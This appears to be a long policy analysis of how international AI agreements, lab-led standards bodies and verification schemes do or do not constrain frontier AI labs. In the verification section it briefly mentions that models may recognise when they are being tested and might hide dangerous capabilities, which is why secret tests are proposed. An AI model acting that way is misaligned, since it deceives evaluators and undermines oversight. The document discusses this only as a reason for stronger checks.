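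A member must apply the convention to the AI activities of its public authorities and of companies acting on their behalf. For all other private AI activity, it "shall address risks and impacts" in a manner that fits the convention's purpose. It can do this by applying the convention's principles and obligations to private companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". When it signs or ratifies, it must declare how it will do this, and it may amend that declaration at any time.

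Judging by the explanatory report, the second option might require little of a state. The duty to address risks is binding, and a state must do more than acknowledge them. But it doesn't necessarily need new legislation, and may use "administrative and voluntary measures". The report's list of measures that could implement the treaty includes industry agreements that support self-regulation.

A government could therefore join the treaty, point to pledges its labs had already made, and argue that it had met its obligations. The labs would carry on as before, on terms they had chosen themselves, even though the treaty was fully binding. Other members could argue that the pledges were not "appropriate", since the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but they would have to pursue the objection by negotiation.

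The first published draft of the Council of Europe's AI convention, from June 2022, covered AI activities by both public and private actors. It also gave people affected by AI specific rights, such as a right to human review. The July 2023 draft dropped the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights, and the final text did not restore them (Stoyanova, 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

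It is harder to establish who wanted this, because the Council of Europe keeps states' negotiating positions confidential. Stoyanova asked for the preparatory papers in 2025, and the secretariat replied that they were not public. Much of what is known comes from *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws on interviews with people involved in the process.

According to Hoxtell, the negotiators argued over whether the treaty should cover companies only if a state opted in, or by default unless a state opted out. The United States insisted on the opt-in, with support from Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Congress was still debating how to regulate AI, and President Biden's administration didn't want a treaty to set rules before Congress did. American negotiators accepted binding rules for government use of AI, including by contractors, because existing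 policy and law supported them.

EU officials wanted the opt-out, which was closer to the EU's own AI Act, and argued that leaving companies out would make the treaty less effective. But the European Commission and many EU governments cared more about attracting members than about ambitious wording. They could accept less ambitious wording because companies in the EU would have to follow the AI Act in any case.

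Civil society groups pushed for companies to be covered without exception. In March 2024, shortly before the final round of talks, more than 90 organisations signed an open letter to the negotiators. AlgorithmWatch's *The Council of Europe's Convention on AI* (2024) quotes the campaigner Angela Müller warning that the treaty could give corporations "a free pass" to develop and use AI in their own interests.

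Hoxtell's conclusion that the opt-in side won is a fair description of the politics, but it overstates what the treaty permits. A state that ignored private companies would be complying under a real opt-in, but it would breach Article 3, which requires states to address the risks from companies and lets them choose how. The weakness is that a state may choose measures too light to have any noticeable effect on labs.

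Two months before the civil society letter, three American technology trade groups asked Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, to keep binding requirements for private companies out of the treaty. In SIIA's *Council of Europe AI Treaty Letter* (2024), they argued, among other things, that leading AI companies had already promised the White House to submit new systems to outside testing and label AI-generated content, and that adding obligatory commitments could derail this progress.

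This is a clear example of an industry citing a voluntary pledge to oppose a binding rule, which worries people who regard soft law as a substitute for hard law. It does not show that the argument worked, because the draft had stopped covering companies directly six months before the letter. Hoxtell also found that company representatives said fairly little at the talks because they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Their attendance fell considerably after the July 2023 draft. Companies may save their lobbying for rules they expect to constrain them, so this lack of interest is some evidence that the treaty would not constrain them.

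The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the treaty's entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. The treaty cannot take effect before February 2027, because at least three months must pass after the fifth ratification.

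Three signatories had filed declarations about private companies. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the principles and obligations through the AI Act, which already binds labs that sell in Europe, so ratification adds little or nothing to what those labs must already do. Once the treaty is in force, ratification could make the Act harder to repeal, but this protection is limited because the EU could amend its declaration and switch to other measures.

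The United States signed the convention in September 2024 and has filed no declaration. Hoxtell thinks it very unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Ratification may be unlikely under other presidents too. While the convention was still a draft, the Global Governance Institute, in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, found it difficult to imagine the US Senate ratifying any major new human rights treaty. The negotiators weakened the provisions on companies partly to keep the United States in, and may have gained only its signature by doing so.

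### Coverage

A rule covers a particular piece of a lab's work only if it applies to that company, that type of activity, and the country in question.

A summit text may cover the companies that signed it, those based in a member state, or those above some threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model. A threshold exempts small firms that pose little danger. But if labs learn to build equally capable models with less computing power, the threshold will miss models it was meant to cover.

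The activities that matter most are training, internal use and release. A lab trains a model, often lets its own staff use it for months, and then may or may not sell it. Thieves could steal a model before its release, and a model that its developers cannot control could do harm inside the company. A rule that applies only at release does not address either risk. It also would not have required anything like Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model.

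The convention exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Civil society groups wanted clear obligations from the design stage onwards. Hoxtell reports that governments feared rules on research would stifle innovation and argued that the risks arise when people use a system.

According to the explanatory report, a system that emerges from exempt research should in principle comply with the convention once it is available for use, and so should its design. The exemption therefore mostly postpones coverage of models that a lab releases, but it might be permanent for models that a lab keeps to itself. It is unclear whether a model that thousands of a lab's employees use every day counts as "available for use", and the answer could determine whether the convention covers some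 of the most capable systems in existence.

The convention also excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. A lab's work for an army or intelligence agency could therefore fall outside rules that apply to the same model when a hospital uses it. In a reversal of the usual positions, American officials wanted national security included, partly so that governments that disregard human rights could not comfortably join, but the EU's member states would not accept it.

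A text that applies in particular countries can cover companies based elsewhere. The EU's declaration applies to companies that sell, make available or use AI systems in the European Union. It therefore covers what an American lab offers to customers there, but not the lab's use of an unreleased model in California, even though that model may be more capable than anything the lab sells.

### A commitment that asks nothing of labs

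In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their governments had not said this together before. But "affirm the need" is weak wording, and the statement had no legal force, no way to check compliance and no one to rule on violations.

Even a treaty with the same content and strict inspections would not have constrained labs, because governments decide whether to use nuclear weapons and a promise about that decision binds only them. It could affect a lab indirectly if a defence ministry refused to buy a system whose use would break the promise, but the lab could still train and release any model.

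The statement may also have changed little for the governments. The United States had already adopted human control as its policy in 2022, though the statement may have had more effect on China, which had been less explicit in public. Rivals who agree on one limit may still find it easier to agree on another, and even a small reduction in the risk of nuclear war would be very valuable. But the statement doesn't cover AI companies, so it shouldn't be counted as progress in regulating them, however important its subject.

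### When a missing state empties a text

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom refused. Their refusal was a diplomatic blow, and many people considered it a serious one. The practical loss depends on what the two governments could have made AI labs do, and on whether the statement called for it.

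The American absence looked fatal to the text's coverage, because most of the leading labs and most of their computing power are in the United States, and no other government can regulate how those labs train their models as directly. Britain's absence mattered less because, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, Britain has neither America's direct influence over the industry nor the EU's power to shape markets. Its absence still mattered, since Google DeepMind, which they call the most influential British AI company, began in London.

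The Paris statement listed shared priorities, such as making AI accessible, trustworthy and sustainable, but gave labs no specific duties. Even if the United States and Britain had signed it, no lab would have had to do anything differently. The Bletchley Declaration, which both countries and China signed, imposed no duties on labs either.

The refusals are also poor evidence that the text was demanding. Vice President JD Vance used the summit to warn against excessive regulation, which suggests that the US government disliked the direction. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, which is partly an objection that the text did too little.

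A state's absence does the most damage when a text contains real duties that the remaining members cannot impose on that state's companies by other means. Suppose a treaty required 30 days of outside testing before release, and every country joined except the United States. The members could still require the testing from any lab that wanted to sell to them, so American labs would have to comply or lose those markets. If the treaty limited training instead, market access would be a much weaker tool, because members would have to find out how a developer had trained its model and then refuse the finished product on that basis.

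A state's absence can also weaken the obligations of the states that remain. If the United States stays out, for example, and labs elsewhere would accept limits only as long as their American rivals did, their governments will be reluctant to bind them alone. The agreement can then lose most of its effect, even on labs outside the absent state.

### The case for soft texts

Vague or non-binding agreements can still be worth signing. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments, companies and activists often have good reasons to prefer softer arrangements. Soft texts are usually quicker to negotiate, easier for rivals to join and simpler to revise.

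The Council of Europe's AI treaty took much longer to produce than the Bletchley Declaration. The Council's ministers asked for a study of a possible treaty in 2019. The first draft appeared in June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and the final text came in 2024. More than two years later, the treaty binds nobody. Governments finished the Bletchley Declaration in time for a two-day summit. Both the United States and China signed it, whereas China took no part in negotiating the treaty.

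Perhaps the best argument for looser commitments is that they leave room to learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Stoyanova recounts that the 2020 feasibility study for the convention gave a similar reason for a looser treaty, namely that detailed duties might be premature. Today's tests, if written into a treaty, could be obsolete before it took effect. Changing them might be slow, since amendments to the convention need the acceptance of every member, whereas leaders can replace a declaration at their next meeting.

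Broad principles can also last. Hoxtell compares the convention with the Council of Europe's older treaty on cybercrime, which has remained relevant for decades partly because it is not tied to particular technologies. National courts and regulators can make initially vague principles more precise as cases arise.

These advantages are strongest when a text is soft in both form and content. The convention's provisions on private companies combine the slow procedure of a treaty with wording about as flexible as a declaration's. Its defenders can answer that even a loose binding duty to address private risks gives campaigners and later governments something to build on. The drafters expected states that chose "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach over time, but the convention sets no deadline for doing so.

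Learning also requires someone to collect evidence and someone to act on it. The Bletchley summit did well at collecting evidence, since its mandate led to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition drew on more than 100 experts. But the report makes no policy recommendations, and no government must change its rules in response to the findings.

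## Independence: who writes the rules, pays for them and judges compliance

A clause may be weak because governments wanted it that way or because the companies did. In June 2026 the heads of three labs proposed new international AI institutions to the G7, and by September their companies were planning a standards body of their own. Even a demanding rule can fail to constrain the labs if they pay the people who judge compliance.

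### Capture, consultation and agreement

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) defines capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Critics often call a rule captured simply because the industry likes it, but under this definition they have to show what the public interest required, that the rule moved away from it in the industry's favour, and that the industry meant this to happen and worked for it.

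The first of these is a judgement, like the no-agreement baseline, and Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to state it openly so that others can dispute it. The last one means that some bad rules don't count as captured. For example, the Council of Europe's AI treaty is weak on private companies mainly because the US government wanted that for its own reasons, so on the available evidence it was not captured.

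A regulator can usefully consult a lab about how long a test takes, provided it compares the answer with other evidence and then decides for itself. Consultation becomes dangerous when the regulator has nobody else to ask. Companies and the public can also sincerely want the same thing. For example, a lab may favour compulsory security standards because it, like the public, fears the theft of its models.

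Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one, from weak capture, where the industry has made a rule less useful but it still does some good. Suppose that without a rule labs would give outside testers 10 days with a model, the public interest requires 30, and the labs lobby the rule down to 20. This is weak capture because the rule still adds 10 days. So a rule can constrain labs even after they have weakened it, and a committee's independence doesn't guarantee that its rules will change anything. Independence mainly affects how far a rule goes and whether anyone will apply it honestly when a lab objects.

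### Where dependence can enter

A body can be independent of the labs in some respects and rely on them in others, so it helps to ask about each separately:

- Agenda: who decides which problems the rule-makers take up?
- Drafting: who writes the rule and the tests?
- Funding: who pays, and can they stop paying?
- Access: can evaluators examine a model without the lab's permission?
- Judgement: who decides whether a lab has complied?

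Influence over the agenda is the hardest kind to see, because it may consist of keeping proposals from being made. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, thirteen named advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named companies' control of information. The outcomes they feared most were an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that favoured some goals at the expense of others. The counts reflect what experts believed, so they are a good guide to where to look for influence but don't measure how much companies had. They also date from before lab executives had lunch with the G7.

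The AI for Good Global Commission gives companies a formal role in setting an agenda. The president of Rwanda, the chief executive of Salesforce and the head of the UN's telecommunications agency launched it in July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe a body of roughly 44 members, including heads of state and executives from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The commission described its priority as helping the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. That aim is worthy, and it would also give several members more customers. The commission writes no rules for labs, so companies have little to shape in their favor. The risk is that it takes up time that leaders might have spent on rules.

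The best-documented recent case of drafting is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how a company can comply with parts of the AI Act. Independent experts wrote the code. But in *Coded for privileged access* (2025), the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that companies building the models had dedicated workshops with those experts, while most other participants had far fewer ways to contribute. Both groups exist to oppose corporate lobbying, and we can't tell from unequal access what the companies gained. Meta refused to sign the finished code, saying it went beyond the Act, which suggests that at least one company did not get what it wanted.

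The companies have since asked for a larger role in Europe. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want cybersecurity risks handled through fast-changing industry practices developed alongside government oversight.

### Comparing requests with results

Political scientists often estimate lobbying success by preference attainment, which compares what a group asked for with what it got. In a simple version, the analyst measures how far the first draft was from the company's preferred rule and what share of that distance had disappeared in the final text:

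attainment = 1 − (distance from final text to preference) / (distance from first draft to preference)

A lab might want 10 days of outside testing when the draft requires 30 and the final rule requires 15. The gap between the lab's preference and the requirement then shrinks from 20 days to 5, which gives a score of 0.75.

The score does not show that the lab caused the change. A finance ministry trying to save money might have insisted on 15 days by itself. The score can also miss real influence. If officials write 15 days into the first draft because they expect the lab to complain, nothing changes afterwards and the lab scores 0.

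The analyst also has to know what the company really wants. A lab that would accept 10 days may ask for none as an opening bid, which lowers its score to 0.5. A company's public requests can also conflict with its executives' spending. Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to a political group that opposes restrictive AI rules. An analyst would get a different answer from OpenAI's speeches alone than from its president's spending.

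A match is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a record of who met whom, a draft that changed after the meeting, or an official's explanation of why it changed.

### What the labs asked for at Évian

For example, at the G7 lunch on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international AI rules, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum on testing. Hassabis also wanted a US-led standards body, and Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" into different sets of rules. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the coalition but that no binding commitments emerged.

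One of these requests appears to match part of the summit's texts. According to Tanner and colleagues, the G7's declaration on protecting minors online includes a move from isolated national regulations towards a harmonised framework. But officials usually negotiate such declarations well before the leaders meet, and governments have their own reasons to want compatible rules. Without evidence that the labs reached the drafters earlier, the match is probably due to labs and governments separately wanting the same thing.

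By mid-July the three executives agreed on much more. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that all of them wanted outside testing before release and a US-led body that could set standards, certify compliance and limit access to systems it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how to structure that body. According to SiliconANGLE, Amodei had earlier suggested something like the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency. Hassabis preferred a body closer to the industry.

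In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis proposes an American standards body. The federal government would oversee it, industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and open-source developers. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that passed certain thresholds on them would count as frontier. Labs would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous capabilities in areas such as hacking and biology. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs.

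The voluntary stage would add little to the access that the June executive order and the labs' federal testing agreements already provided for. The compulsory stage could constrain labs a great deal, but the proposal sets no date for it and doesn't name who decides whether the tests are good enough. If the labs help design the tests and help decide when the tests are good enough, they can postpone the compulsory stage indefinitely.

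Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, along with independent audits (Kahn, 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

### How the White House plan stalled

The idea moved quickly at first. Within days, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal and that the White House was reviewing it. In mid-August, officials described the plan to President Trump and to several companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

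Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was unhappy with the proposed standards body. He had written that month that a policy delaying releases by even one month would seriously endanger America's lead over China. He then spoke to Trump by telephone, and accounts of the call differ. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) says he reportedly advised Trump against the idea. *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (The News International, 2026) says Trump placed the call, and that Zuckerberg did not ask him to drop the plan but argued that anyone appointed to the body should share Trump's light-touch approach. If the second account is right, Zuckerberg was asking for influence over who would judge his company, which might have served Meta nearly as well as having no regulator.

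David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, was promoting a weaker alternative modelled on the film industry's voluntary age ratings. 张 reports in *Meta扎克伯格曾私下致电特朗普：别设AI监管机构* that Sacks argued the film industry's standards had headed off more intrusive government intervention. Sacks was unusually frank about the motive, which is to accept a mild rule in order to prevent a stricter one. Constantin (2026) points out in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that the industry would have run either version.

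By late September the draft executive order had stalled for lack of support inside the administration, but the labs went ahead with a standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the largest AI companies were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and as of early December it had apparently not opened.

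李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese summary of that report, lists the authority's intended work. The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how labs should keep promises they have already made, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be in the first round of evaluations, though a more capable model could bring them in later.

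| Request | Who wanted it | Position by autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US-led coalition on AI rules | Amodei, Hassabis | No binding commitment at Évian |
| International testing forum | Altman | No binding commitment at Évian |
| Voluntary review up to 30 days before release | Hassabis | Similar access already available under the June order |
| Standards body under federal oversight | Hassabis | Draft order stalled; labs plan a body without oversight |
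| Compulsory review for US deployment | Hassabis, as a later stage | Not adopted |
| No policy that delays releases | Zuckerberg | No compulsory review adopted |

Meta did best judged by preference attainment alone. The evidence that it also had influence is better than usual, because a private call took place at the right moment and, according to the Chinese summary, the order stalled after Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, publicly opposed it. But the sources are anonymous, and Sacks was pushing in the same direction. Trump had also ruled out compulsory licensing in June, two months before the call, so he may already have agreed with Zuckerberg.

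The other three labs' motives are harder to infer from this result. They had reportedly wanted federal oversight, but the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government got involved. A self-governing body may therefore be their second choice. Or they may have expected it all along, since labs risk little by asking for strict supervision that the government is unlikely to provide. The authority's founding documents should help settle this, because labs that wanted a supervisor would presumably leave room for one, for example by letting a federal agency take over the power to approve the rules.

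### What FINRA has and the planned authority would lack

Hassabis, the White House and the three labs all took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private, non-profit body that regulates American stockbrokers. It covers more than 3,000 firms and about 630,000 individuals, and its members' fees pay for it. It works because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

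When FINRA wants to change a rule, it files the proposal with the SEC, which normally publishes it for comment and can reject it. FINRA's examiners then inspect firms, which must hand over the records they ask for. If FINRA punishes a broker, the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA itself. Firms can't avoid FINRA's oversight by resigning, because a broker that deals with the public generally has to be a member.

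| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, subject to SEC approval | The standards body, with labs consulted on early tests | The authority that the three labs are founding |
| Who pays | Members, through fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Access | Members must hand over records | Voluntary, later a condition of US deployment | Undecided whether it will run its own tests |
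| Who judges | FINRA, with appeal to the SEC | The standards body, working with federal agencies | Enforcement powers not set out |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |

Without a body like the SEC, nobody outside the industry can reject a rule that is too weak, and nobody can discipline the authority if it overlooks a breach by one of its founders. A lab that dislikes a decision can leave, and a lab such as Meta need never join. Competition law may also be a problem. Rival companies that agree to delay products or set entry conditions for smaller firms risk an antitrust case, and government supervision is one of the things that can protect them. The authority might therefore find it hardest to coordinate a slowdown, which is what would constrain its members most.

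Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that Bill Gates and others criticized self-regulation that same month. Some people in the industry worry instead that the authority will shut out competitors, especially open-source developers, by writing standards that suit its founders. Both complaints could be right, because the three labs could write rules that they can easily meet but that are expensive for everyone else.

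Having a supervisor does not guarantee strict enforcement, as FINRA's record shows. Kahn reports that a former enforcement chief thinks FINRA's fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors by labelling high-risk firms as restricted. It labelled none in the first year, while SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought qualified. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it may be inclined to see more wrongdoing than FINRA does, but the absence of any labels is still hard to explain if the power was meant to be used.

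### Who pays the judge

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of whom have advised federal agencies on AI, think a FINRA-style body reporting to the SEC could work. Their main concern is its funding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, they compare a body that labs pay to evaluate them with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate how likely the company is to repay. Investors rely on the rating, but the issuer can go to another agency if it expects a low one, so an agency that is stricter than its rivals loses business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed, and the public lost trust in the system.

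The comparison only partly fits the planned authority, because issuers could choose among several agencies, whereas labs would face a single body. But if three labs each pay a third of that body's budget and may leave at will, a ruling that drives one out still costs the body a third of its income. A levy that every lab must pay by law, whatever the verdict, would remove most of the pressure to avoid such rulings, but it again requires a government.

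FINRA tries to protect its independence by requiring public members to outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues consider this insufficient because the public members' interests can change over time until they no longer represent the public, a problem called "composition drift." The researchers would instead have only neutral funders pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested," and have the labs pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations.

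They would also tie funding to access. Labs now decide for each release whether outsiders may see a model, and make them sign a non-disclosure agreement, so an evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may not be invited back. Under their plan, each lab would commit to providing both money and access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally, so it could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect evaluators considerably better than board seats would, though someone would still have to be willing to sue if a lab broke the contract.

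Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, is more worried about the agenda. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he argues that technical standards alone would solve the companies' problem of conflicting national rules while letting governments appear to act. He wants the G7 to accept the labs' offer on two conditions: governments and civil society must help write the standards, and the standards must be enforceable, as those on bank capital and money laundering are in practice. He also wants the standards to cover how labs treat competitors and customers. The labs had not offered to discuss that, and a standards process they designed would probably leave it out.

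Google and Meta donate to Brookings, which discloses this beneath the article. The donations don't seem to have softened Wheeler's argument, since he asks for more regulation of both companies. But they show how hard it is to find an expert institution that no AI company helps fund.

### The reply that only the labs know how

Defenders of an industry-led body have a good practical argument, since most of the people who can test the most capable models work for the companies that build them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Hassabis gives the same reason for industry funding, which would have to be large enough to attract first-rate staff and pay for the computing power for testing.

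According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a frontier developer (apparently OpenAI) published a policy blueprint in June that called for strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing centre. CAISI seems to have lost influence instead. The administration replaced its first choice as director, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Excluding everyone who has worked at a lab protects a regulator from one kind of dependence, but it may leave the regulator unable to check what the labs tell it.

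The planned authority has the opposite problem. Its working group discussed possible scientific advisers including Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject extremely well, but Christiano's board seat would be a conflict of interest if he had to rule on an OpenAI model, however honest he is.

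The labs' expertise is a better reason to consult them than to let them judge compliance. An engineer at a lab can explain how a model might hide a dangerous capability without deciding whether the model passes. Hassabis partly accepts this, because he wants the standards body eventually to write its own secret tests, so that labs cannot train their models to do well on them. Even with secret tests, someone has to interpret ambiguous results, and the person best able to do so may again be the one who built the model.

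ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, would therefore always leave the final decision to the government. Government examiners would check every developer at first, and accredited private verifiers would help only once their market was robust enough to resist capture. This plan would be more independent but slower, because the government would first have to hire the examiners. The labs' plan could start within months, and its defenders can reasonably argue that an imperfect body now is better than an independent one that arrives after the most dangerous models.

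### Basel II

Bank regulators faced a similar choice about expertise in the late 1990s. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for capital, the shareholders' money that lets a bank absorb losses. Under its first agreement, a bank had to hold $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, however risky the company was. In 2004 the committee published a second agreement, Basel II, which let large banks use their own models to estimate the risk of their loans. If a bank estimated that a loan was half as risky as the old rule assumed, it needed only $4 of capital per $100.

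Ranjit Lall (2012), in *From failure to failure*, attributes this to large international banks. In his account, they reached the committee early, while the agenda was still open, and persuaded it to accept their internal models. Smaller banks and banks in developing countries arrived later, when the main decisions were hard to reverse, and fared worse. Lall thinks the large banks had this advantage because they got information about the process early.

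Other scholars are less convinced. Kevin Young (2012) studied the banks' lobbying of the same committee in *Transnational regulatory capture?* and found that they had plenty of access but often failed to turn it into influence. Many supervisors also believed that a large bank's models measured risk better than a crude fixed rule could. If they agreed with the banks for that reason, the industry's intent and action explain less of the outcome. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a regulator who learns about risk models mainly from banks may come to believe in them without any pressure.

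Basel II matters for AI whichever explanation is right. Regulators let banks measure their own risk because the banks had the best tools for measuring it, but the banks also had a reason to want low estimates. A lab that designs and runs the tests in its own safety framework is in much the same position. Lall's point about timing also applies to the Standards Authority. Three labs are now deciding who will lead it and what it will cover, and a developer or consumer group that joins in 2027 will mostly be commenting on their decisions.

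### A panel that the labs do not run

The UN's scientific panel on AI comes much closer to independence from the companies. Its members come from all five UN regions, and the labs neither appoint them nor approve their reports. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues still questioned its independence in a July 2026 critique titled *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. As the title implies, a panel has to demonstrate its independence, and being part of the UN is not enough. Readers would need to know who chose the members, what interests they have declared and how they settled disagreements.

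The panel could also depend on governments. They created it and decide whether to renew its remit, so members might hesitate to criticise powerful states. The co-chairs' refusal to recommend policies gives governments less to object to. It also means the panel does not judge labs or write rules, so a company gains less by influencing it than by influencing a standards body.

The labs still control much of the evidence the panel most wants. The panel reviews existing research and cannot order a lab to hand over a model or internal test results. If a lab keeps its most capable system for its own staff, the panel can describe that system only as far as the lab allows.

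## Verification: how an outsider can tell whether a company complied

The UN panel can describe an unreleased model only as far as the lab allows, and any other judge of a summit rule would have the same problem, however independent. Verification lets someone other than the lab establish whether it complied. Transparency is weaker. If a lab publishes a report saying it gave outside testers 10 days with a model, anyone can read the claim, but checking it requires further evidence, such as the access logs or the testers' own account.

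Ways of checking on AI labs can be roughly ranked by strength. The weakest is a company's own report, and the strongest is inspection by right, where the inspector may demand access whether or not the company agrees.

| Rung | What the outsider sees | Who grants access | Who may publish | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | What the lab chooses to write | The lab | The lab | The lab leaves out awkward facts |
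| Report in a common format | Each lab's answers to the same questions | The lab | The lab, or the body that collects the answers | Nobody checks the answers |
| Outside review of documents | Internal records, sometimes staff | The lab | The reviewer, often after the lab's redactions | The lab selects the records or removes evidence |
| Outside testing of the model | How the model behaves | The lab | Depends on the agreement | The model may recognise the test, and its behaviour does not show what the lab did |
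| Inspection by right | Whatever the law or treaty entitles the inspector to see | The law or treaty | The inspecting body, within legal limits | The inspected party hides a site or withdraws |

Outsiders can check compliance with many rules without seeing a company's internal records. Anyone can look online to see whether a lab has published a safety framework, and testers know how long they had access to a model. But only Anthropic's internal records would show whether it had broken its rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model to develop others.

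### What labs report about themselves

In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The company was less certain in a private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

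The public knows about the difference because Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but readers couldn't tell from it how close to 2 the company was. In a self-report, a true statement that leaves out the uncertainty is much harder for an outsider to catch than a false one, which may eventually come out.

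A common format reduces this freedom because every lab has to answer the same questions. The main example in AI is the reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of the Hiroshima Process, named after the city that hosted the 2023 summit. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched the framework in February 2025, and it was updated in May 2026. Companies that choose to take part fill in a questionnaire about, for example, how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD posts the answers online.

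Suppose three labs fill in a questionnaire on how long outside testers had with their latest model, and they answer "10 days", "12 days" and "sufficient time". The third answer stands out, as it wouldn't in a report the lab designed itself, and a journalist can ask about it. But if the first lab actually gave testers four days, the questionnaire wouldn't reveal it. Better questions wouldn't help, because taking part doesn't give the OECD the right to see a lab's logs.

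### Outside review of documents

The next step is to let someone compare the company's claim with its records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that labs hire independent reviewers to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It separates this from an adequacy review, in which reviewers judge whether following the framework would keep the risks acceptable. A lab with an undemanding framework could pass a compliance review every year and still fail an adequacy review.

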